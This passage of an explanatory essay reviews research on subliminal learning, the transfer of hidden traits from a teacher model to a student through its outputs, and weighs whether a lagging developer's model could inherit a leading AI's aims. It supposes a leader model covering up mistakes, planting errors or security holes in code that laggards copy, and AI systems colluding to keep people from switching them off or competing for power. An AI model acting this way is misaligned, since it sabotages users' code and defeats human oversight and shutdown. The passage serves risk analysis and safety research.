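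Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even with a shared base. It depended on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of training that saves compute by keeping the model's parameters fixed and learning a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions before each question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. Before training, the figure was 9%.

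Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is usually absent when developers train all the parameters. But they also produced it without LoRA by penalising large changes to the model. More data made the effect stronger, so copying on a larger scale could increase the risk.

These experiments mostly involve simple preferences, which are very different from a plan to help another AI take over. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method worked in only one of four models and failed to transfer the statement "AI is superior to humans". A more harmful trait can leave traces in the text a model generates, though. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) examined text from a teacher inclined to give malicious replies. On average, five tokens in each sequence accounted for about 71% of the difference between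 that teacher and a neutral one. But finding those tokens required knowing which trait to look for.

A laggard that starts from its own base model and trains on the leader's written answers is therefore unlikely to pick up the leader's aims subliminally. It could still pick up anything that is visible in the answers, such as a habit of covering up mistakes. The leader could also put errors or security holes into code that it expects laggards to copy.

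The risk is greater for laggards built from the leader's older models. A stolen copy starts with whatever aims the original had, even without subliminal learning. If its owners then train it on a newer model's outputs, the two models may well share a base. The risk would increase further if they could use the newer model's probabilities as well as its text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) transferred a preference for bears to a small model through on-policy distillation. Some of the effect remained even after the researchers removed animal names from the training signal.

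A laggard that inherited the leader's aims could become its ally or its rival. If both models aimed to keep people from switching AI off, they might work together. If each sought power for itself, they would be rivals even though their aims looked the same. In either case, the laggard's owners could no longer rely on it to protect them from the leader. They would be safer with a base model that the leader had no part in making, even if it started several months further behind.
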